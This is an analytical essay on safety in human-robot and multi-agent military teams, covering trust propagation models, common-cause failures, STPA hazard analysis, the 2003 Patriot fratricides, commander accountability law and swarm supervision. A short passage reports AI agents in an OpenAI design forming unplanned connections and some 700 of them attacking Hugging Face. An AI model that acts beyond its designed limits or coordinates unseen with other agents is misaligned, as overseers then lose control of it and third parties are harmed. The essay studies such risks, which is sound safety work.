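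Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, proposed a mathematical model for such teams, the trust inference and propagation model. It keeps two running totals for each person and robot: α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Expected trust is α/(α + β), a number between 0 and 1. After working with a robot that succeeds on a share *p* of its tasks, a person updates the totals directly:

α → α + *s* × *p*

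β → β + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Here *s* and *f* describe how strongly that person reacts to success and to failure. Because *s* and *f* can differ, the model can represent someone who forgives slowly.

The second update uses a teammate's report. Let *t* be the listener's current trust in the robot, *r* the trust that the teammate reports, and *w* the listener's trust in the teammate. If the report is lower than the listener's own trust, the bad total grows:

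β → β + *f*′ × *w* × (*t* − *r*)

If the report is higher than the listener's trust, α grows in the same way, with its own constant *s*′. If the report matches it, nothing changes.

Suppose the corporal and the sergeant both start with α = 8 and β = 2, so each trusts the drone at 0.8. When the corporal flies it, it labels only two of ten images correctly. With *s* and *f* both set at 10, the corporal's α becomes 8 + 10 × 0.2 = 10 and β becomes 2 + 10 × 0.8 = 10, so the corporal's trust falls to 0.5. The corporal tells the sergeant, who trusts the corporal at 0.9. With *f*′ also at 10, the sergeant's β becomes 2 + 10 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 4.7, and the sergeant's trust in the drone falls to 8/12.7, or 0.63. The sergeant, who has never used the drone, loses more than half as much trust in it as the corporal does.

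Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people, who searched for threats with two simulated drones. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one of the drones, chosen at random, then rated it and shared the rating with their partner. On the scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version that ignored partners' ratings had errors of 0.085 and 0.107.

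Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the researchers tested the full model on the same ratings they fitted it to, and it had two more adjustable numbers for each person and drone than the simpler version. The set-up also gave the partner's rating unusual influence, because it was the only information a person got about the other drone in that session. The basic finding, that people change their minds about a robot they haven't just used after hearing from someone who has, is still believable.

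The model assumes that people report their trust honestly and as a single number. This was reasonable in an experiment that paid each pair for its joint performance, but a corporal who wants to avoid carrying the drone may report trust less honestly.

It also counts a repeated opinion as new evidence. Suppose the corporal doesn't fly again but repeats the same rating of 0.5 the next day. The sergeant's trust is still higher than that, so β grows again and trust falls from 0.63 to 0.58, even though there was only one bad flight. People may really do this, since a story that everyone in a unit keeps repeating can feel like many stories. A unit could guard against it by passing on what happened, such as "two out of ten on Tuesday", along with the opinion.

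In the TIP model, one drone's failure cannot lower trust in another, because each robot has its own totals. Distrust of a robot can still spread from one person to another. The model therefore assumes component-specific trust, which is roughly what the pilots showed and the people watching gauges did not. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) credits TIP as the first mathematical framework for teams with several people and several robots, but to describe a team of novices, the model would probably need an extra term for the pull-down effect.

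### When one failure is evidence about the rest

Researchers mostly treat system-wide trust as an error, which it was in the gauge experiments, because the seven good aids were perfect no matter how the eighth performed. Outside the laboratory, machines often share software, sensors or a supplier, and in those cases one machine's failure is evidence about how reliable the others are.

The beta-factor model for common causes gives a rough estimate of how much one drone's failure raises the chance that another will fail. Suppose each drone has a 10% chance of failing on a mission. If failures are independent, then after one drone fails, its neighbour's chance of failing is still 10%. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the neighbour's chance rises to about 18%. If half do, it rises to about 53%, and the commander would be reckless not to worry about the other drones.

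Distrust can also be reasonable when the machines share nothing that could fail on the day, because the commander may not know how reliable this type of drone is. Suppose that drones from nine batches in ten fail on 5% of flights, and drones from the remaining batch fail on 50%. Before the first flight, a drone from an unknown batch has a 9.5% chance of failing. If it fails, the batch is slightly more likely to be bad than good, and the chance that a second drone from the same batch fails on its next flight rises to about 29%. The people who imagined falling oxygen masks were in a similar position. They knew only that one part of the aircraft had gone wrong, and poor maintenance could affect the landing gear too.

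Later evidence should lower this estimate quickly. If the second drone then completes ten flights without a fault, a bad batch becomes very unlikely, and the estimate returns to about 5%. Someone who still distrusts the drone after that is making a mistake, as were participants who marked down aids they had repeatedly seen give the right answer. Suspicion is easiest to justify at the beginning, when people have the least experience.

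A commander who grounds all ten drones after one failure never sees how well the others would have flown, and so gets no evidence that might correct the distrust. Flying two or three of them over safe ground would provide that evidence, as would asking an engineer what had failed. A cracked lens is little reason to distrust the other drones unless they all landed on the same rocks, but a software fault may be present in every one of them.

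Stopping every machine after one fails can be right even when the others are still trustworthy. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant whose subsystems function independently, but which is safe only when all of them work. After a single failure the plant is no longer safe, so its operator may do best to stop using the working subsystems too.

Psychologists have given less attention to the opposite error, trusting machines separately when they share a weakness. This error may become common with language-model agents, since a planner, a worker and a checker can have different names but run on the same model. Lopez and colleagues list as an advantage that designers can add separate voices without altering the underlying system. But if one program controls every room in a house, giving it four voices would encourage people to blame the living-room assistant for a fault that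 could appear in the kitchen next.

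## Finding the points where a failure would spread

A simple diagram would show that all four voices in such a house belong to one program. In *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, Assaad asks planners to map a whole team this way and mark the critical points. She expects most of these points to be where different platforms meet, such as aircraft and ground vehicles. But she doesn't explain how to draw the map or how to tell which points are critical, and the survey team alone has 91 possible pairs to check.

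Engineers have developed procedures that fill in some of the missing detail. They use one to work out who could do each task, another to identify which commands could be dangerous together, and a third to trace faults along the flow of work.

### What makes a point critical

A critical point is a dependence whose failure stops or endangers other members. A planner who looks for critical points by counting messages can mistake a busy link for a critical one. The survey drones may exchange positions every second, but a lost exchange rarely matters, because another follows a second later. The commander may send the section only one order all day, to halt, and if it doesn't arrive, the soldiers may walk into an ambush.

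An unreliable agent is not necessarily critical either. Reliability engineers separate the two with a measure called Birnbaum importance, which is the difference one member makes to the team's chance of success:

*I* = *P*(success if the member works) − *P*(success if the member fails).

Suppose again that any eight of the ten drones can cover the area, and that each drone and the single relay vehicle have a 90% chance of lasting the flight. The program has a 93% chance of getting a complete map if the vehicle works and no chance if it fails. The vehicle's importance is the difference, 0.93. For any one drone, the chance of a complete map is 85% if the drone works and 70% if it fails, so its importance is 0.15. The vehicle is therefore about six times as important as a drone, even though they are equally reliable.

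A member's own reliability does not affect its importance, so a drone with worn motors that fails on half of its flights would still score 0.15. But because it fails so often, repairing it might be nearly as useful as improving the vehicle. Making that drone perfect would raise the team's chance of success by about eight percentage points, compared with about nine for making the vehicle perfect.

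The measure depends on what counts as success. If success means only a complete map, the commander's order to halt has an importance of zero. The measure also requires probabilities, which nobody has for a new team. REPA, which picks the agent most worth repairing, likewise needs records from a team that is already running, but planners need a method that works from a drawing of the team.

### A table of who can do what

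The interdependence analysis table that Johnson and colleagues used in the Virtual Robotics Challenge starts with the tasks. The analyst breaks the job into tasks and subtasks and writes beside each one what it requires, such as a skill, a piece of knowledge or a clear view of something. The remaining columns list different ways for the team to do it. In each, one member is the performer and the others are possible supporters. Every cell gets a colour:

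| Colour | Member doing the task | Member who might help |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability, but not enough | Can supply help that the performer needs |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds is marked orange for a heavier load, and so is a person who could take the rest of the weight. A robot that usually recognises coffee mugs is marked yellow, and so is a person who could confirm what it has seen.

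The analyst then looks for members who lack something a teammate could supply, and for unreliable members whom a teammate could back up. Overlapping abilities may also let the team work faster. After choosing which of these relationships to support, the analyst works out who must be able to observe, predict or direct whom. Once engineers have built features to meet those requirements, they check the table again, because each new feature can create or remove a dependence.

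A row with only one workable option marks a critical point. In the contest, the row for the robot's footsteps had only one, because the operator couldn't help with balance. Johnson and colleagues call this a critical path, and they put a lot of effort into making the walking software reliable. They didn't write software to recognise the hose, because the operator could do that easily and they expected that software would never be as reliable.

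That decision created a new requirement, since the robot still had to know where the hose was. The engineers gave the operator a virtual hose to drag into place on a 3D model of the scene. In the five contest runs, the operator corrected the virtual hose's position 34 times after first placing it, and any of those errors could have spoiled the task.

The colours can also hide a dependence. The operator was rated as able to see the hose only because the engineers had already built a screen that showed the robot's video. If the video failed, many of the operator's cells would change colour at once, even though the operator's own abilities would be the same. An analyst can catch this by checking what each colour depends on, but filling in the table doesn't require that check.

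### Commands that are dangerous together

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with what the team must avoid. It treats safety as a control problem. Even if no part breaks, an accident can happen because somebody gave the wrong command, or the right one at the wrong time.

Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied STPA to a design in which one operator supervises several drones. (This is Elias Johnson, not the Matthew Johnson who led the work on the table.) The analysis had four steps:

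1. List the losses to avoid, such as a death or a failed mission, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as drones flying too close together.
2. Draw who controls whom. Here, a program called the fleet controller proposes plans, the operator approves or denies them, and the controller sends tasks to the drones.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or keep it up too long.
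4. Work out how each unsafe case could arise, and what design would prevent it.

One unsafe case was an operator approving a plan too late, when it no longer suited the mission. This could happen if the plan became urgent after the controller sent it and nothing alerted the operator. It could also happen if the controller revised the plan so often that the operator never finished reviewing one version before the next arrived. In the second scenario, the operator approves no plan in time even though neither has failed, since the controller is keeping its plan up to date and the operator is checking carefully.

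The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions. One question was who should check that an approved plan still makes sense if there is a delay before the drones carry it out. STPA can show that this question needs an answer, but it doesn't provide one. It also gives no probabilities, so designers still have to decide which of the 65 recommendations to follow first.

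Standard STPA examines one controller's commands at a time, which is awkward when several members can act on the same thing. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, therefore identified nine "collaborative dynamics", or ways in which controllers work together. The examples here come from the invented survey team:

| Dynamic | Example |
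|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The commander and the program agree on which house is the possible target |
| Lateral coordination | Two drones settle which of them goes through a narrow gap first |
| Mutually closing control loops | A soldier sees a drone drifting and tells the program, which corrects it |
| Shared authority | The commander and the program can both send a drone down |
| Transfer of authority | The commander hands control of a drone to a sergeant |
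| Dynamic authority | The program may move drones freely until the section advances |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The sergeant takes command when the commander's radio fails |
| Dynamic membership | One drone leaves to recharge and another unit's drone joins |
| Dynamic connectivity | A hill cuts the vehicle off from half of the drones |

Kopeikin and colleagues used the list to sort 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than systems in use, which suggests that designers are moving towards interactions that standard STPA handles badly. The researchers warn that their sample doesn't represent all systems.

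Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, builds a method called STPA-Teaming on this list. Analysts use it to look for unsafe *combinations* of commands that involve gaps, overlaps, transfers or mismatches in authority. Roughly, a gap occurs when nobody gives a command that the situation requires, and an overlap occurs when two members both act where only one should. A transfer can go wrong while control passes from one member to another, and a mismatch occurs when members act on different ideas of who is in charge.

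Mismatched instructions contributed to a mid-air collision between a Russian airliner and a cargo plane over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. An air traffic controller told the airliner to descend, while its automatic collision-avoidance system told it to climb. The cargo plane's system told its crew to descend. Both aircraft descended, and 71 people died. Either aircraft could probably have descended safely if the other had climbed or stayed level.

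To find dangerous combinations of commands, the analyst lists every way in which the members could give or withhold their commands. Two controllers with two commands each have 2⁴, or 16, combinations. The analyst checks whether each one could be dangerous in some situation. A second list covers timing, such as one member starting a command before another has finished theirs. For each dangerous combination, the analyst then considers how each of the nine dynamics could have caused it.

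The list grows very quickly, because *n* members who can each give *m* commands produce 2^(*nm*) combinations. If each of the survey team's 14 members could give two commands, there would be about 268 million combinations, and an analyst who spent one second on each would need eight and a half years. Kopeikin addresses this with an algorithm that groups similar cases and automates part of the search. For ten identical drones, for example, it may be enough to check whether none, one or several descend, which reduces 1,024 cases to three. But grouping assumes that the drones are interchangeable, which is false if, for example, only the drone at the edge of the area can see a particular road.

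### An unsafe combination in the survey team

Suppose the survey team's planners apply this method before a mission. The loss they most want to avoid is the death of a soldier, and one hazard that could lead to it is the section entering ground that nobody is watching. The analysis program can send a drone down for a closer look at anything suspicious. The commander can order the section to advance. Only one drone is watching the lane that the section will use, which gives four combinations:

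| Program sends that drone down | Commander orders the advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Safe, but the mission waits |
| Yes | No | The lane is unwatched, but nobody is in it |
| No | Yes | The section moves with a drone watching the lane |
| Yes | Yes | The section enters an unwatched lane |

Only the last combination is unsafe, and it can arise while every agent works as designed. The program detects something odd beside a barn and sends the drone to look, as it should. The drone goes and keeps reporting that it is healthy. Its neighbours cover a gap only when a drone stops reporting, so they stay where they are. The vehicle relays every image, but none shows the two men carrying a rocket launcher into the lane. The commander sees no flags there and orders the advance.

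The critical link here is from the program to the commander, who takes the absence of a flag to mean that the lane is empty. But the program also sends no flag when it has no recent picture, and nothing alerts the commander when one drone leaves the lane. The relay vehicle has a higher Birnbaum importance, since the whole survey stops without it, but the commander would notice at once if the images stopped and would probably hold the section back.

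A map of handovers would include this link but might not reveal the danger, because the program's order to the drone clashes with the commander's order to the section, and the program and the section have no direct contact. The interdependence table might not reveal it either. A drone can watch a lane and can inspect a barn, so both rows would be green, and the colours alone wouldn't show that it can't do both at once. A careful analyst would add this, because Johnson and colleagues include time among the things a task requires.

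One design change would be to let a drone leave the section's route only after another drone has taken its place. If none is free, the drone stays and the program prompts the commander for a decision. This rules out the unsafe combination as long as the program has the section's route.

That condition creates a new dependence, because the rule will protect the wrong lane if the commander changes the route by voice and nobody tells the program. STPA therefore requires analysts to examine every change for new hazards. Here, that second analysis would probably lead to a rule that each new route must be entered in the program before the section moves.

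### Following a fault along the arrows

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to "left shift" safety work, which means moving it to an earlier stage of design. The method starts with an activity diagram, a flow chart that gives each person or machine its own lane. Larwood and colleagues mark every arrow that crosses between a human lane and a machine lane, because one side has to interpret what the other has produced at those points.

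At each of these arrows, the analyst asks a standard set of questions, which the engineers call lenses. One lens covers whether the person uses the machine's output as its designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or ignores it. Another covers how often the machine's output is acceptable, whether its mistakes follow a pattern, whether the same input always produces the same output, and whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. It also covers whether the machine reports its confidence and copes with conditions slightly outside those it was designed for. The analyst rewrites each general failure in terms of the actual job, then traces its causes back through the diagram and its effects forward.

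One invented example is a program that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. It is based on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. One possible failure is a recommendation that the controller can't understand. Tracing this failure backwards might lead to unusual data, or to an order that keeps changing because of small changes in the input. Tracing it forwards shows that it wastes the time the program was supposed to save. If it happens repeatedly, the controller may start ignoring the program or following it without understanding it.

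This is nearly the same problem as the drone operator who never finishes reviewing a plan. It is mildly reassuring that two different methods lead to it, but the analysts may have been looking for it, since automation researchers have long known that operators struggle to keep up with automation.

Tracing also shows that some parts of a team dampen a fault while others amplify it. Suppose the survey program flags an object whenever it is more than 50% confident that the object is a weapon. If its confidence wavers between 49% and 51%, the flag keeps appearing and disappearing, and a commander who reacts each time will repeatedly stop and restart the section. If the flag appears at 60% and disappears only below 40%, such small changes no longer switch it on and off. Engineers call this hysteresis, and most thermostats use it for the same reason. But a real launcher at 55% may never get a flag.

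Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed method for tracing a fault because they think the tracing depends too much on the system, so two analysts could follow the same fault to different places. Their method also concentrates on arrows between people and machines, so analysts would need to extend it to find a slow drone that holds back the rest of its formation.

### What the methods found in use

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a design in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is the most direct evidence that looking at combinations helps. But Kopeikin also invented the method, and a second look at a complicated system will often find something new. The comparison would be stronger evidence if a separate group had repeated the older method with the same amount of time. The new causes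 matter only if they could plausibly occur.

A related method, STPA-Coordination, comes from Kip Johnson's 2017 doctoral thesis. It checks each command against nine elements of coordination, which are different from Kopeikin's nine dynamics and include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues applied it to teams of people and autonomous machines in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025). *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment then used it on a course for drone operators.

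The Norwegian system, Valkyrie, has three types of drone. The five-day course consisted of a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Operators controlled up to three drones and took turns in two roles. The mission operator gave the drones tasks and watched what they found, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages and instructors' comments. They focused on two sessions on February 1, 2024. Strong gusts cut one of these sessions short.

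The drones' emergency procedures worked reliably when a radio link failed or a battery ran low. Most of the trouble came from how people and machines understood one another. Operators sometimes couldn't tell whether an instruction was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when swapping roles, which delayed tasks. Spoken alerts such as "new detection" were useful one at a time, but with several drones in the air they could overwhelm operators, who then missed other cues. Operators were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue with a task.

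Stensrud and colleagues recommend clearer signs of who has authority and what each drone is doing, along with more practice in changing situations. They also drew the team as a network of jobs instead of people, with lines for information, commands and coordination. This seems sensible for a team whose members swap roles, because "manage the batteries" stays in the same place in the network when a different person takes it over. But the network also includes the instructor, who gives feedback and won't be there on a real mission. If the team's coordination partly depends on that feedback, a network drawn in training will include support that the team won't have on the mission.

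It is unclear how much STPA-Coordination contributed. The method was used because observers had already noticed coordination problems on the course, so it may have organised known problems more than it predicted new ones. That is still useful if it leads to better requirements. Stensrud and colleagues say that the resulting changes directly improved operators' understanding of authority and alignment with the drones, but they report no before-and-after measurements.

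Simulators can train people cheaply and let them practise dangerous situations safely. But they rarely reproduce the stress, weather and time pressure of a real flight, and operators who do well in a simulator may become overconfident. Planners therefore shouldn't assume that a link is harmless just because it caused no trouble in simulation.

### Links that appear after the analysis

All of these procedures require somebody to draw a diagram of the team before it starts work. Kopeikin and colleagues distinguish systems whose members were designed together from those whose members meet in the field. A diagram of the second kind will always be incomplete. If another country's drone joins the survey team halfway through a mission, the planners may not know what it does when its radio fails, and its designers may never have heard of the relay vehicle.

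Agents can also create links that the designers meant to rule out. OpenAI's design gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face no connections, so an accurate map of it would have shown no critical points. An analyst considering dynamic connectivity, one of Kopeikin's nine dynamics, might have asked what would happen if the agents found a way to communicate, but might not have imagined 700 of them attacking another company.

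Even a correct map may show a critical point that nobody using the map can fix, because the agent at that point belongs to another organisation. Reid and colleagues therefore list the risks, the controls and who can act on each control. An army team could similarly write the name of someone who can act beside each critical point.

Testing in stages can reveal some links the analysts missed. An earlier report from the Gradient Institute, described by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends controlled simulations first, then monitored pilot programs. Planners can update the map after each stage, while a surprise is still unlikely to do much harm.

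None of the studies shows that these methods reduce accidents, and proving it would be difficult. Suppose a team has one serious accident in every thousand missions, and a good analysis halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 47,000 missions with the analysis and as many without it, which is more than most armies fly with one design before they replace it.

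A cheaper experiment would test the predictions instead. One group of analysts could use STPA-Teaming and another an ordinary map of who relies on whom, with the same time and the same drawings of a simulated team. Each group would name the ten faults or combinations of commands it expected to do the most harm. Researchers could then introduce these into the simulator, along with others chosen at random, and compare how much harm each set did. Stensrud and colleagues suggest fault injection for studying how teams recover when coordination breaks down, and their simulator uses the same controls as the real drones.

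## Why commanders are told to understand these links, and whether they can

A list of critical points is useful only to somebody who can act on it. In *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, Assaad gives that job to the commander, but she states the requirement without arguing for it. Four premises would support it:

1. The commander decides whether and how to use the team, and answers for the result.
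2. The harm from one agent's failure depends on its links to others, which its own reliability does not show.
3. Sound decisions to launch, continue, reassign or stop therefore need knowledge of those links.
4. Commanders can gain that knowledge in a form they can use, and in time to use it.

If the fourth premise is false, telling commanders to understand the links only makes them answerable for something they could not have known. In that case, the army would do better to use smaller teams or give the decision to somebody else.

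### Who decides, and who answers

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. It makes no exception for attacks planned with software. Australia is a party to the protocol, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

Commanders can also be held responsible for crimes committed by forces under their control, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule, in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, is hard to apply to machines because a drone can't commit a crime. A commander whose team of drones kills the wrong people is more likely to be questioned about the decision to launch it.

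American policy is more specific. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, as well as less autonomous ones. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The heads of the major American commands must use these weapons in ways consistent with how the weapons were tested and how their operators were trained.

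The training clause, which is the closest to Assaad's claim, requires the armed services to make sure that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions. The organisation that supplies the weapon therefore owes commanders this understanding, and they don't have to work it out alone.

The directive's wording refers to one system at a time. It requires tests to include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, and it requires someone to watch for changes in a fielded weapon's data inputs. Either could reveal a dangerous link, but no clause requires anyone to record which agents rely on which others.

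The directive also leaves out unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the survey team's drones and relay vehicle, even though their pictures determine where soldiers with rifles go. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring many of the links under the same rules as the weapons.

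This text may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, a deadline that passed on September 3, and yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, still described the update as pending. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that sentence is about civil liberties and privacy. An assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations includes a broader reading, that the memorandum places accountability for AI use in the military chain of command.

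Other governments use different words for a similar idea. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, lists "appropriate human oversight" as the British standard and "clear human responsibility" as part of NATO's. Australia's 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons describes a "system of control" that relies on checks from design through training to use, not on one person at the moment of firing.

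The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closest to the third and fourth premises. It asks states to train people who use or approve military AI until they understand its capabilities and limits well enough to judge when to use it. The United States launched the declaration and Australia endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding.

These texts give more support to the claim that the commander is accountable for the result than to the claim that the commander decides it. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and engineers set the confidence level a program must reach before it flags a target. By the time a team reaches its commander, other people have settled much of what it will do. The commander can still decide whether to send it, where, for how long and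 with what limits.

### What the Patriot batteries lacked

The use of Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a well-documented test of the second premise. Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion, its missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 23 with a crew of two. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Military aircraft carry a transponder that replies to a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The Patriot crew sent the signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was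 self-defence.

The inquiry found several contributing causes. The computer's criteria for this kind of missile were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace than it should have. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

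A broken transponder is a small fault unless someone is aiming at the aircraft. This one became fatal because a missile crew depended on the transponder's reply and had lost their other means of checking. An engineer who knew only how often transponders fail could not have predicted the harm.

Patriot's record also looked excellent. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and had almost certainly destroyed every one. But the task force also counted 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and 60 Patriot units. If every flight could meet every unit, there would be about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and a one-in-a-million error would be expected two or three times. Most flights came near only a few units, so the true error rate per encounter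 was presumably higher.

The task force attributed this to more than a fault in Patriot. Planners had assumed that radar aircraft, warships and Patriot batteries routinely shared tracking data. In practice, the links were often missing or could not match one system's tracks with another's, so a battery could be operating with little information from other systems.

The second aircraft was an American Hornet, which a Patriot crew mistook for a ballistic missile on April 2. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes on autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer saw an apparent missile approaching and ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it could fire by itself once the launchers were ready, although neither the mode nor the order was dangerous alone.

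The case supports the second premise, with one reservation. Patriot's broad criteria were a weakness in Patriot itself, so engineers might have found it by testing one battery against recordings of friendly aircraft. That test would not have shown that an aircraft with a silent transponder would encounter a battery with poor communications.

In June 2026, US Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how its updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident, because a host country could then withdraw permission for American bases or flights.

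### Decisions that turn on a link

Knowing about a link is useful to a commander only if it could change a decision. The crew that shot down the Tornado could hardly have known that the aircraft's transponder had failed. But the commanders above them most needed to understand the link, because they could have known that a battery was fighting without its communications equipment and that transponders sometimes fail. They could then have told that battery to wait longer before firing in self-defence, or kept friendly aircraft away from it.

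Waiting is also dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile might have killed the crew. A commander who knows the link can see that a battery with a poor picture of the airspace should probably wait longer than one with a good picture, but not how long either should wait.

*Lessons in Learning* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, examines what tests of single systems miss. It begins with an invented case set in 2035. A surveillance drone reports a tank hidden among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area and then dive onto a target. They come from different manufacturers. One identifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, and the other is highly confident that it is a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents the munitions from asking a person, and their batteries are running low.

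Each munition might have passed its own tests. The danger is that they have no agreed way to settle a disagreement, and testing either one alone would not reveal this. CNAS says they could fail to agree even if they were still exchanging messages.

The commander would need to know what the machines have in common, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a tank and a friendly carrier were equally likely beforehand, and that each of the three machines identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, and two report a tank while one reports a carrier, the vehicle is 95% likely to be a tank. But suppose the surveillance drone and the first munition run the same recognition software and always make the same mistakes. Their two reports then count as one, and the chance that the vehicle is a tank drops to 50%, which is far too low to justify an attack. The commander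 could not tell these cases apart from the reports and the reliability of each machine, because both are the same in each case.

The third premise is too strong if it means that every decision requires such knowledge. If a swarm has two spare drones, it can lose one without the commander having to decide anything. A commander who spends a minute learning which drone failed and why has a minute less to spend on the lane where the section is about to walk.

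CNAS's case is also fictional. It shows how a team of machines that each work properly could still fail, but not how often this happens or how much a better-informed commander would help. The Patriot inquiries are stronger evidence because they examined real deaths, although an investigator who knows the outcome can always find a link that somebody should have noticed.

### One commander and a hundred robots

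The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because a person's attention is limited and a team can grow. Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can manage with a measure called fan-out, associated with Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich:

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1,

where *NT* is the neglect time, or how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and *IT* is the interaction time, or how long the person needs to deal with it. If a drone needs ten seconds of attention and can then manage alone for 50, one person can run six of them. To run 100 in this way, each would have to manage alone for 990 seconds, or sixteen and a half minutes.

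If the commander instead directs five groups of 20 robots, and each group still takes ten seconds, a group needs to manage alone for only 40 seconds while the commander directs the other four. The commander's load falls because the robots in each group decide among themselves who does what, which makes them depend on one another more.

DARPA tried this in a programme called OFFSET, which aimed to use swarms of up to 250 robots in cities. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), by Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker, reports on OFFSET's final field exercise at an American military training site, where one "swarm commander" ran missions with drones and ground robots. Adams has compared the job to that of a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and adjusts it but doesn't move each player.

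The researchers estimated the cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical components of the commander's workload from measurements taken during the missions, and combined them into an overall estimate. This estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but according to Oregon State University, where Adams works, it usually stayed there for only a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions, sometimes in difficult conditions. The researchers conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots of different kinds.

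This is good evidence that such a swarm need not overwhelm the person in charge. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary officer could do the job, because the swarm commander belonged to the team that put the system together. One person commanded the swarm, but a hundred robots also need other people to change batteries and recover broken machines.

The short periods of overload may matter more than their length suggests, because a failure creates extra work and the commander is therefore most likely to be overloaded when a fault is spreading. Similarly, the remote assistants in San Francisco had a manageable workload until the traffic lights went out.

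Completing a mission also doesn't show that the commander understood the links. A swarm can succeed because nothing critical failed, or because its software recovered without help. Researchers who study situation awareness sometimes freeze a simulation and question the operator about what is happening. They could test a commander the same way, for example by asking which robots would lose contact if a particular relay failed, then disabling the relay to check the answer. A commander who answers correctly has the knowledge that the fourth premise requires.

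The OFFSET result seems to conflict with the Norwegian course, where spoken alerts from several drones could overwhelm operators even though none controlled more than three. Much of the difference is probably due to how experienced the operators were and what information reached them. The Norwegian operators were students who had to deal with individual drones, while the OFFSET commander was an expert who directed groups.

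Commanders at lower levels may have even less attention to spare. Two American captains, Kenton Comstock and Steven Krajewski, wrote in the Marine Corps Gazette (2019) that a Marine who operates a robot has to take his eyes off his rifle sights to look at a screen. They wanted every squad to have a dedicated operator for now, and machines that need less supervision later. They also thought commanders were wrong to ask for "more autonomy", because that request usually produces a machine that repeats one task, such as flying a fixed route with a camera, when the squad needs one that can switch tasks as the situation changes.

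### When a command comes too early

Commanders of a swarm have to know when to give an order as well as what to order. In 2012, Walker and colleagues used the term *neglect benevolence* for cases where a swarm does better if its operator waits a while before giving a new command. The term is based on the older idea of neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops.

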